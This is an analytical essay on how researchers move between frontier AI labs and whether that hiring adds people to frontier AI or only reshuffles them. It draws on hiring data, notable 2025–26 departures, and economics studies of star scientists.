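By the summer of 2026, reporters were routinely covering researchers' moves between AI labs. A researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic has only changed employers, but her move may still add someone to frontier AI if DeepMind replaces her. The labs were also growing quickly, and they can't all have grown by hiring from one another.

### How fast the labs grew

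The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people at ten AI companies. It compiled the data in August 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki counted research scientists, machine learning engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, interns or customer-facing staff. Some researchers have no public profile, so the true number is probably higher.

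Since 2022 the sector has grown by 23 per cent a year. Research and engineering staff grew by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI, 152 per cent at Anthropic and 27 per cent at DeepMind. Nolan describes the sector's figure as growth in hiring and the labs' figures as growth in headcount. If all four figures measure headcount, even DeepMind grew slightly faster than the sector. Some of DeepMind's growth may have come from existing Google staff, because Google moved its Brain researchers into DeepMind in April 2023.

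Zeki also found that DeepMind made about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Neither quarter was typical. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in the earlier one, and if Zeki counted Brain's staff as hires, the figure of 12 is far too high. The later quarter wasn't over when Zeki collected its data, and it included an unusual run of departures.

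SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to see how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. This measures loyalty more directly than the ratio of hires to departures, which can be high even when employees are not loyal.

| Company | Yearly growth since 2022 | Hires per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
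| Meta | Not reported | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |

Anthropic's ratio is 11 times DeepMind's, yet the two labs kept almost the same share of their recruits. The retention figures are older and cover all staff, but different growth rates alone could produce most of the gap between the ratios. If two labs each lose 10 per cent of their staff in a year, one that grows by 10 per cent makes two hires for each departure, while one that doubles in size makes 11.

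SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Differences in the labs' sizes may also explain part of this. If DeepMind had ten times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 1 per cent of each lab's engineers moved to the other, ten people would join Anthropic for each one who left it for DeepMind.

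### When 100 people leave DeepMind

In the 12 months before Zeki's count, 60 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind joined one of three rivals: Anthropic (25 per cent), Meta (21 per cent) or OpenAI (14 per cent). Over the same period, DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left.

With 200 arrivals and 100 departures, DeepMind would have gained about 12 specialists in language models and related systems, even though Zeki found that it was losing ground in language models. These specialists made up 15.6 per cent of the people who joined, or about 31, and 19.2 per cent of those who left, or about 19. They could still have become a smaller share of the larger staff.

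This is only an illustration, because it applies one quarter's ratio to a full year's percentages. But the exact ratio doesn't matter much, since the number of specialists rises as long as DeepMind makes more than about 1.2 hires for each departure.

DeepMind's share of hiring has fallen more in Europe. It made 49 per cent of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. It may still have hired as many people there as before, if total hiring in the region grew by a factor of 2.6. But DeepMind's founders once benefited from having few competitors in London, and a researcher there can now choose between DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. If DeepMind hadn't hired them, a researcher in 2026 would have been much more likely to join another frontier lab than one in 2012.

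### Where the new staff came from

Zeki's figures on destinations don't show where DeepMind's 200 arrivals came from. Their origins matter more than destinations for measuring net addition, because hiring a researcher from Meta fills a vacancy at DeepMind but opens one at Meta.

The ratios limit how much of the hiring at DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic could have been moves among the four. DeepMind has the lowest ratio, at two hires per departure, so the group made at least two hires for each departure. A move from one of the four to another counts as one departure and one hire. Even if everyone who left one of them had joined another, at least half of the hires would have come from outside the group. If 60 per cent had done so, as at DeepMind, the outside share would have been at least 70 per cent.

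This calculation combines ratios from different periods, and "outside" includes people who were already doing frontier work at Microsoft, xAI and start-ups that train large models. It also includes anyone who left DeepMind for a start-up in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2026. Still, these labs can't have grown mainly by taking people from one another.

The sector's growth supports the same conclusion. If the ten companies grew at 23 per cent, they had about 3,900 more researchers and engineers in 2026 than a year earlier. According to *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025), American universities awarded 4,854 AI-related PhDs in 2022, and about 70 per cent of such graduates took private-sector jobs the following year. That is roughly 3,400 people, many of whom went to banks, start-ups and other employers. New American PhDs therefore can't account for all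 of the growth, and probably account for well under half. The rest must have included engineers from other companies and researchers trained abroad.

Growth this fast is hard to reconcile with the supply elasticity of 0.14 estimated from American patents. At that elasticity, the ten companies would have had to more than double pay every year to attract 23 per cent more people. Either AI researchers and engineers respond more to pay than inventors do, or many came for other reasons, such as excitement about ChatGPT.

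Employment records give some direct evidence of where OpenAI's recruits came from. Business Insider analysed records from the data company Live Data Technologies and found that about a quarter of OpenAI's hires had come from Google, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Nearly half of OpenAI's hires in the previous three years had come from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, so more than half had come from elsewhere. SignalFire names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the payments company Stripe as the AI labs' main sources of staff, but gives no percentages.

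These figures mislead in two directions. They cover everyone OpenAI hired, and Denain and Hutcheson found that sales jobs had become a much larger share of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A salesperson from a software company counts as coming from "somewhere else", so the share of researchers who came from the big technology companies was probably higher than the share of all hires. But most people at those companies don't do frontier research. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and an Apple engineer who had never trained a large model could be a net addition to frontier AI.

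It is harder to say how many of the newcomers the safety-motivated labs added. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably led Google and Meta to hire more researchers than they had planned. If so, some of the people OpenAI added to frontier AI never worked for it. But another company might have released a similar product a year or two later, in which case OpenAI mostly made that hiring happen sooner.

### Meta's campaign and the start-ups

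News coverage since 2025 has focused on a few researchers wanted by several labs. In summer 2025, Zuckerberg made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to staff Meta's new superintelligence group, according to OODA Loop. Fortune reported that on one Friday in June, Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

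Meta made enormous offers to selected people and so avoided one of the main costs of defensive hiring, which is higher pay for all of its own researchers. Dario Amodei refused to match the offers because he thought that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, ran the start-up Thinking Machines Lab and raised about $2 billion for it in July 2025. Four of its co-founders left within about a year. Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI had tried to hire from Facebook in 2016, went back to that company, now called Meta. In January 2026 two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with their colleague Sam Schoenholz. The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI that summer.

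*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives several likely reasons for the departures, including higher cash pay elsewhere, a shortage of computing power and doubts about the start-up's products. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher also suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had hired Murati's staff partly to hurt her fundraising. That would be defensive hiring in the strict sense, but it is one person's guess.

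Everyone who returned to OpenAI had done frontier work there before, so these moves added no researchers directly. The moves could still have added some indirectly if Thinking Machines filled the vacancies with people from outside the field.

### The departures from DeepMind in 2026

In June 2026, DeepMind, which had once boasted that nobody ever left (Fortune, 2026), lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini language models and a co-inventor of the transformer, went to OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from a start-up, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, went to Anthropic. His AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel soon followed.

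In August, Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. On the same day, Hassabis announced that he would hand over daily management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chairman. David Silver had left earlier in the year to start his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

Shazeer's move was a reshuffle, because he worked on frontier language models before and after it. Jumper's is harder to classify. A researcher who left protein research at DeepMind to work on Anthropic's models would be a net addition to frontier AI, even though both companies are frontier labs. But *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), reports that DeepMind had already moved Jumper and Adler to a team working on AI for programming. If that was frontier work, they entered frontier AI at DeepMind, before either changed employer.

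Other AlphaFold researchers made similar changes. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind, and DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026, some of them to projects based on Gemini. A large lab can add people to frontier AI by moving them from its own scientific projects, and counts of moves between companies miss these transfers.

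The founders of Discovery Loop are also hard to classify. If the start-up trains frontier models, they have only changed employers, though it may recruit others who are new to frontier AI. If it does something else, their departure has reduced the number of people working on frontier AI, at least for now.

### Why famous moves overstate reshuffling

Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025* lists 42 publicly reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to September 2026, involving 38 people. Fifteen of the moves were from OpenAI to Meta. A machine compiled the list and surely missed many moves, but it gives a sense of scale. Zeki tracked 20,900 people, about 550 times as many as are on the list.

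Moves that make the news aren't a fair sample of hiring. Newspapers report it when a Nobel Prize winner goes from DeepMind to Anthropic, because the researcher and both employers are famous, but not when Anthropic hires an engineer from a bank. A list of moves between frontier labs also leaves out, by definition, everyone who joined from somewhere else.

Four of Keenable's 38 moved twice, and Zoph left OpenAI for a second time only months after returning. Axios describes labs hiring from the same small pool at the very top, but most of the people who joined the labs after 2022 were never in that pool, so these careers make the field look more closed than it is.

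### The professors who joined in 2026

Professors who join AI companies get more attention than most newcomers because students and colleagues notice when they leave. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. Even if those companies employ only half of the people Zeki tracked, 80 professors would be less than 1 per cent of their technical staff.

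Several of the 2026 recruits were computer scientists. The Chinese financial journalist 张 reported in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that The Information had listed Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to DeepMind in March. The list also included Maissam Barkeshli, a physicist who joined Anthropic.

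Of these four, only Jain is described as on academic leave, and it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 80 are on leave. A professor who returns after a year has added one researcher-year to frontier AI, while one who stays may add decades. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to remain in industry because he thinks it would be very hard to give up a company's computers. After a period of leave at Anthropic, the philosopher Ben Levinstein decided to stay there and give up his post at Illinois, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

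Professors also disagree about whether labs still let them split their time between industry and university. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that joint appointments had declined because companies now pay millions for a full-time commitment. Others Sternlicht interviewed had seen no change. If Bari is right, each professor who joins a lab now adds more hours to frontier AI, and has fewer left for students, than each Oxford professor who joined DeepMind part-time in 2014.

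A professor's field affects the count even more. Since May 2026, Google and Anthropic have hired three economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The economists study how AI affects jobs, and their work is meant for governments and businesses. These hires took people out of universities without adding anyone to the training of frontier models. The same is probably true of some of the philosophers.

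Mathematicians and physicists are more likely to be net additions, as Jared Kaplan probably was. OpenAI has recruited people who studied black holes, string theory and pure mathematics, while Anthropic has sought physicists. But a physicist entering AI in 2026 has more labs to choose from than when Kaplan worked with OpenAI in 2018, so any one lab deserves less credit for bringing her in.

### How publishing helps rivals find researchers

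Published papers help labs tell which researchers are worth hiring. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, measured how much these papers matter. She started with about 96,000 people with PhDs from America's top 60 computer science departments, found LinkedIn career records for more than 40,000 of them, and matched these records to conference papers and patent applications.

Wu compared researchers who had just published with similar colleagues who hadn't. A new paper made researchers outside the six largest technology firms 27 per cent more likely to change employer within a year, and 51 per cent more likely to move to one of the six. Both probabilities were small to begin with, so the 51 per cent increase amounted to only 1.8 percentage points.

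Better researchers publish more, so papers alone can't separate the effect of being visible from the effect of being good. Wu therefore used patent applications. About a quarter of the papers by company researchers had a matching application, which usually indicated a more valuable idea. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so the researcher's employer knows about them before rivals do.

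In the year after publication, researchers with a matching application were less likely to leave than those who had only a paper. The pattern reversed once the applications became public, and over three years those researchers became 13 per cent more likely to change employer and 35 per cent more likely to join one of the six firms. Their ability hadn't changed, but rivals could now see more evidence of it. Employers can evidently keep good researchers for longer when rivals know less about them.

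DeepMind has also become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher reviews of papers and a six-month embargo on some of its generative AI work. DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from using its research. Wu's results suggest that the rules should also make its less famous researchers harder for rivals to find.

But the rules may have made some researchers more eager to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened around the time it tightened the rules. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab but then had to build products for Google. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused departures, because OpenAI and Anthropic were also offering shares that could become very valuable when the companies went public.

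Wu's findings may not fully apply to DeepMind, because the effects were strongest outside the six largest firms, and Google is one of the six. Employers already see a job at DeepMind as a sign of ability, and labs with many former DeepMind staff can ask them who did the best work. Other employers didn't need another paper to notice Jumper, but the embargo is more likely to hide a young researcher who has just solved an important problem as part of a large team.

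Secrecy at the labs could increase net addition. If Anthropic can't see who is doing the best work at DeepMind but can still read what students and professors publish, it has more reason to recruit from universities. But good researchers would also stay longer in places where they are less useful. In Wu's simulation, publishing patent applications at the same time as papers raised computer scientists' total innovation by about 5 per cent, partly because the best people reached more productive employers sooner. The number of researchers stayed the same, so some moves between employers can speed up research without adding anyone.

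## Would the same people have done the same work elsewhere?

Suppose that without OpenAI, the 2015 graduate would have joined Google Brain. Frontier AI would have had the same number of researchers, but she might have done different work. At Google she might have spent four years improving the company's translation service, while at OpenAI she might have spent them making language models larger. If the work on language models did more for frontier AI, OpenAI sped up the field by hiring her, even though it didn't add a researcher.

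### From a university to a company

Akcigit and colleagues measured what AI academics produced before and after they left for industry. As they did for pay, they compared these academics with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, and the comparison covers the three years before and after each move.

By the third year, the people who had joined companies were publishing 64 per cent fewer papers and producing 530 per cent more patents than the comparison group. The two groups had followed similar trends before the move, so the people who joined companies were probably not already losing interest in papers.

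The rise in patents looks very large because academics patent so little. Someone who averaged one patent every ten years would now average one about every 19 months, but the chance of having any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The chance of publishing at least one paper fell by 30 points, or about a third, which implies that roughly 60 per cent of these researchers still published something, down from about 90 per cent.

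How much researchers publish and patent also depends on what their employer lets them disclose. A professor of machine translation who joins Google may publish fewer papers because she now does the same research in private. The figures are strong evidence that people disclose their work differently after they move, but weaker evidence that they work on different things.

The same gap appears in the field as a whole, and it has grown. Industry's share of American AI researchers rose from 48 to 68 per cent, but industry's share of those researchers' papers rose only from 27 to about 32 per cent. The average industry researcher wrote about 40 per cent as many papers as the average academic at the start of the period, and about 22 per cent at the end. Part of the change may come from company engineers who published once and were still counted as researchers afterwards.

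Measures of novelty come closer to showing a change of direction. Academics' research tends to become less novel and less influential after they join a company, according to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*. But companies may keep their best ideas secret, which would make their published work look less novel. Novelty is also a poor guide to how much a project advances frontier AI. GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2 and was more than 100 times larger, so it would probably have scored low on novelty.

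Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that researchers' moves to the top technology firms reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 a year in other areas of computer science. If these researchers had stayed in universities, many of them would therefore have published on subjects with little connection to frontier models.

These comparisons are most useful for recruits who would otherwise have been professors, such as many of DeepMind's first researchers. They can't show whether someone would have done the same work at Google Brain as at OpenAI, because both count as industry. They also cover every kind of company, including the healthcare employers that many older academics joined. They end in 2018, when FAIR and OpenAI still published freely, so a recruit to either lab in those years probably gave up fewer papers than the average recruit to industry. Someone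 who joined DeepMind after it tightened its publication rules probably gave up more.

### Large companies and young ones

Akcigit and Goldschlag studied moves within industry by following more than 760,000 American inventors. When a large, established company hired an inventor, her earnings rose by 12.6 per cent and her output of inventions fell by 6 to 11 per cent, compared with an inventor hired by a young firm. Promotion to management didn't explain the difference.

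Their model gives one possible reason. Suppose an established company earns $100 million a year from a product, and a researcher has an idea that would raise the profit to $130 million but cost $60 million to develop. A start-up that used the idea to replace the company would gain $70 million after paying for development. The company would gain only $30 million in extra profit, so it has no reason to spend the $60 million. But it would lose its $100 million if the start-up succeeded, so it can afford to pay the researcher more than the start-up can, and it hires her and leaves the idea unused.

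Google had a similar reason to be cautious about chatbots, which could answer questions that people would otherwise type into its search engine, where it sells advertising. A researcher who wanted to build one might have got further at a lab with no search business to protect.

If the figures for inventors applied to AI, moving 100 people from Google to a new lab would add as much output as hiring another 6 to 12 people at Google, even though the total number of researchers in frontier AI would stay the same. Akcigit and Goldschlag count firms as young for their first five years, so OpenAI stopped counting as young at the end of 2020.

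These figures may not apply to AI, because frontier researchers need far more computing power than most inventors do, and large companies had the most. A researcher at a young lab may have more freedom but too few processors to make use of that freedom. Patents are also a crude measure of output, especially for people whose main product is a trained model.

### Do companies keep researchers idle?

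In the working paper *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian make the stronger claim that large companies sometimes hire and keep frontier researchers mainly so that rivals can't have them, even if the companies have little for them to do. In this version of defensive hiring, the researcher's work is lost altogether. To prevent this, Wu and Qian propose limits on garden leave, in which companies pay people to stay at home for a period before they can join a competitor.

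The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* argues that Wu and Qian's data show only that one group of affected firms kept more of their skilled employees after a Supreme Court ruling weakened software patents. It objects that the data don't show that these employees were idle, that rivals suffered or that anyone lost an invention. Wu and Qian get those results from the assumptions of their model. The centre is hostile to the wider antitrust campaign against large technology companies, but its objection is sound, because an employer can keep staff in order to use them.

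Weaker patents give a company an ordinary reason to keep its researchers and provide them with plenty of work. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* finds that after *Alice*, a Supreme Court decision that weakened many firms' patents, small affected firms spent more on research and became more secretive. A firm that relies on secrets has good reason to keep the people who know them.

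Garden leave is better evidence that researchers sit idle, but it starts only when someone tries to leave. According to The State of AI, DeepMind researchers in Britain may have to wait six months to a year before they can work for a competitor. If OpenAI hires one of them, frontier AI loses that researcher's work for the length of the wait. Californian courts don't enforce agreements that impose such a wait, so researchers who moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in San Francisco could usually start without one.

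Suppose Wu and Qian are right, and ten of the 100 people a new lab hires from Google had been idle there. The lab then adds ten researchers' worth of work to frontier AI, even if Google replaces nobody. But a new rival also gives Google more reason to keep people idle. If the lab's arrival leads Google to keep idle another 15 people it would otherwise have put to work, frontier AI ends up with five fewer active researchers.

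OpenAI's well-known early recruits from Google all seem to have been active researchers there when OpenAI hired them. Sutskever had helped develop a new method of machine translation, and Józefowicz had worked on a leading language model.

### Did Anthropic's founders speed up language models?

Some critics of Anthropic argue that its founders did the most to speed up AI before they started the company. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Brown and Mann were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and four of Anthropic's seven listed co-founders co-wrote the scaling laws paper. The critics think that if these people had refused to make language models larger, nobody else would have done it so soon, and a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

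According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, the work began when Amodei's safety team wanted to train models using people's judgements of their answers. GPT-1 was too weak to hold a useful conversation, so Amodei worked with Radford to train larger models. In April 2019 OpenAI showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubted that Microsoft should invest in the lab. The demonstration persuaded him enough for the $1 billion investment to go ahead.

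Microsoft then built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics processors. Amodei wanted to use all of them for GPT-3, when a few dozen seemed like a lot for one model. Several colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps, but Sutskever, Brockman and Altman supported Amodei, and his plan went ahead.

That support weakens the critics' case. All three men stayed at OpenAI when Amodei left, and Sutskever already wanted to find out what larger transformers could do. If Amodei had never joined, OpenAI would probably still have built a successor to GPT-2, though it might have been smaller or come a year later.

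The critics have a stronger case about other companies. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Hao reports that the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook also asked for more computers to build large language models, but their managers weren't interested. So a researcher could have found a job at either company and still been unable to build GPT-3.

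But other companies were making language models larger before GPT-3 came out. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values in a network that training adjusts.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
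| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, companies other than OpenAI built models up to 11 times its size. If they had kept up that pace, one of them would have matched GPT-3's size in early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did.

Nine months is probably too short, because the other companies were partly reacting to OpenAI. Nvidia, for example, based its model on GPT-2's design. Without GPT-2, these companies might have started later and scaled up more slowly. The jump from 17 to 175 billion parameters also cost far more than earlier jumps, and a company without OpenAI's confidence in scaling might have hesitated.

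A delay of several years also looks doubtful for chatbots. In January 2020, Google researchers including Daniel De Freitas described a chatbot called Meena. Google didn't release it, and De Freitas later left with Noam Shazeer to start Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Character.AI probably benefited from investors' excitement about GPT-3, but De Freitas was already working on chatbots at Google four months before GPT-3 came out.

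### What the same people did before and after

If a researcher did the same kind of work before she joined a lab and after she left, the lab probably had little influence on its direction. If her work changed when she arrived, the lab may have caused the change.

| Researcher | Before OpenAI | At OpenAI | After OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Speech recognition at Baidu, AI safety at Google Brain | Safety research, then GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Runs Anthropic |
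| Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics | Scaling laws | Frontier models at Anthropic |
| Alec Radford | Image generation at Indico | GPT models | Independent research |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability at Google Brain | Interpretability | Interpretability at Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | Alignment at DeepMind | Alignment | Alignment at Anthropic |

Olah and Leike each worked on the same subject at three companies, so they would probably have pursued it wherever they worked. Kaplan's work changed most. Radford had trained neural networks before, but he hadn't yet built the language models that made him famous.

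Amodei is the hardest to judge. He hadn't trained large language models before he joined OpenAI in 2016, but hardly anyone else had either. At Baidu he had led a speech recognition project that improved as the team used more data and larger networks. In December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, other researchers at Baidu reported that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fall predictably with more data. With his experience, Amodei could have reached similar conclusions at another company, but it might not have given him 10,000 processors.

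The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the first. Amodei kept making models larger at Anthropic, which shows what he believed by 2021, but he may have come to believe it because of what he saw at OpenAI.

People also take ideas with them when they move. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety group for DeepMind in October 2019, and Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into such models after GPT-3 came out. Irving's move didn't add a researcher to frontier AI, but it may have changed what other people at DeepMind worked on.

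Chinese companies now pay a great deal for this kind of knowledge. According to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, researchers there call it a "recipe", meaning the model's size, the mix of training data and the many small tricks that make training work. A single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a recruit who knows which experiments failed can save a company more than her salary. One headhunter estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the training of a large model.

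Zhou Chang, for example, led work at Alibaba on models that handle both images and text. He joined ByteDance in 2024 and helped it catch up in the same area. Cheng Ye'an, a main contributor to models at Zhipu, moved to Moonshot and worked on programming agents, which were a strength of Zhipu's. Both men did much the same work after they moved, so neither move added a researcher to the field. But the moves probably sped up their new employers more than they slowed down their old ones, because the colleagues they left behind still knew the methods.

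Broader evidence supports this. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace how AI specialists moved among 16,000 American firms. The productivity gains that spread between firms through these moves were two to three times as large as those from other information technology staff, after adjusting for the number of people involved. The gains also depended on how the recruits' former employers were organised. Most of the firms studied use AI rather than train frontier models, so the size of the effect may differ at frontier labs.

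A recruit from Google could bring OpenAI knowledge that Google still had, and OpenAI couldn't keep its own discoveries to itself for long. The more easily ideas spread, the less it matters in the long run which lab employed the person who had them, although the first lab to try an idea can still make the advance happen sooner.

### The case of reasoning models

Some people make a similar argument about reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. According to this argument, researchers elsewhere were already trying this training method on a small scale, but their employers invested heavily only after o1 showed that it worked. Some who hold this view think that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped, advanced AI would take another five to ten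 years to arrive.

In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training language models to solve mathematics problems through trial and error. In January 2025, four months after o1, it released a reasoning model that rivalled o1. DeepSeek therefore had much of the technique before it saw OpenAI's result. Copying is easier than discovering, so this step might have taken DeepSeek a year or two without o1, but five to ten years seems far too long.

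Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, had worked on a related idea before he joined OpenAI in 2023. At Carnegie Mellon and then FAIR, he built poker programs that played much better when they had time to search for a good move. At OpenAI, he worked on having language models reason for longer before answering. He would probably have wanted to try this at FAIR too, though OpenAI had better language models to try it on.

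Any one recruit probably has less influence on the field's direction now than in the early years. In 2016 few machine learning researchers took general AI seriously, so the small group who did could choose its first large projects. By 2024 every large lab was pursuing it. But people who can work out for themselves what to try next may still be scarce, even when everyone in the field has the same goal.

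### Imagining a history without the labs

One imagined history leaves out DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the early warnings about AI that inspired their founders. It challenges an assumption common among critics who blame the safety-motivated labs for speeding up AI, that the world would have had more time to make AI safe without those labs.

In this history, AlexNet and transformers still appear, and companies use transformers for translation and customer service. Google, Microsoft and Chinese firms sell modest language models as a routine part of their cloud services. Nobody talks about general AI or tries to make the models much larger. By the time companies discover that larger models work better, they have the cheap, powerful chips of 2027, but almost nobody studies safety. Progress starts later but then moves much faster, and businesses hand over control to systems they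 don't understand.

The fast ending relies on a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while nobody trains large models, the first company to try can make a sudden leap. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, has said that in hindsight the effect seems to have been real. But ChatGPT's success also led companies to invest in chips, so a world with slower AI would probably have had fewer of them. In the imagined history, chips are still plentiful because the Dutch company ASML licensed its chipmaking technology to several other firms during the pandemic. That licensing has little to do with whether OpenAI existed, and the ending would be slower without it.

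A story like this can refute the claim that removing the three labs must have given the world more time for safety research, because one coherent story in which it doesn't is enough. Such a story can't show which outcome was more likely, and the author of this one accepts that it isn't evidence. Someone else could write an equally coherent story in which Google trains a model like GPT-3 in 2021, or in which governments regulate AI before anyone trains one.

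The careers of the people involved help us choose between such stories. The imagined history mostly leaves out where the three labs' researchers would have gone, but most of them would have worked somewhere. Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, with Shazeer and Dean as colleagues and more processors than any other company had. Language models would have stayed small until 2026 only if Google's leaders had refused for years to let the three of them build larger ones.

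## Would a lab slow down if its best researchers left?

Keeping Sutskever would have helped Google build large language models sooner only if he could do something there that his colleagues couldn't. Nobody has measured how much an AI lab slows down when it loses someone like him, but economists have measured what happened in other sciences when leading researchers died, lost their posts or emigrated.

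### When a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tracked people who had written papers with 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After a scientist's death, the average coauthor's output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover.

That fall adds up because a star has many coauthors. The study covered 8,220 of them, according to a press release from UC San Diego, or about 73 for each star. A fall of 5 to 8 per cent across 73 people is like losing four to six of them, on top of the star.

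Coauthors who worked on nearly the same topics as the star lost the most. Working in the same place or being personally close mattered less. They had apparently lost a source of ideas that nobody else supplied, which is evidence that stars are hard to replace.

After a star's death, the field as a whole did better than the star's coauthors. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) studied the subfields of 452 life scientists who died early. Papers by the star's collaborators fell steeply, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent on average, and an unusually large number of these extra papers became highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the subfield. If non-collaborators wrote 80 of every 100 papers, their extra output would make up for a fall of about a third in the collaborators' output.

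So a scientist can be irreplaceable to her coauthors while her field does well without her. But the newcomers brought other ideas rather than simply carrying on her work, and some may have stayed away earlier because she and her allies dominated the subject.

Newcomers would find it harder to enter frontier AI. A biologist who moves into a dead colleague's subfield may already have a laboratory and a grant, but training frontier models takes thousands of processors that only a few companies own. Someone who replaces a departing researcher at a lab gets to use those processors, along with the researcher's code and unpublished results. That should help the lab recover, though the successor may want to build something else. If Dario Amodei had left OpenAI in 2019, for example, his successor might have scaled up in smaller steps.

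### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from public posts. German universities dismissed between 13 and 18 per cent of their researchers within two years, according to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), a Japanese review of the economist Fabian Waldinger's work. Some departments lost more than half their staff, while others at the same university lost nobody. The dismissed researchers were better than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes.

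Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained in the damaged departments with those in the untouched ones. He found that losing colleagues, even very good ones, made no difference to how much the remaining scientists published. But according to an abstract of *Peer Effects in Science*, his paper on the dismissals, the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its PhD students, and professors depended heavily on good coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked.

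This shows that the dismissed scientists had done little to raise their colleagues' output. Their departments still lost the research they would have done themselves, so the finding isn't evidence that they were replaceable. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades, whereas losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

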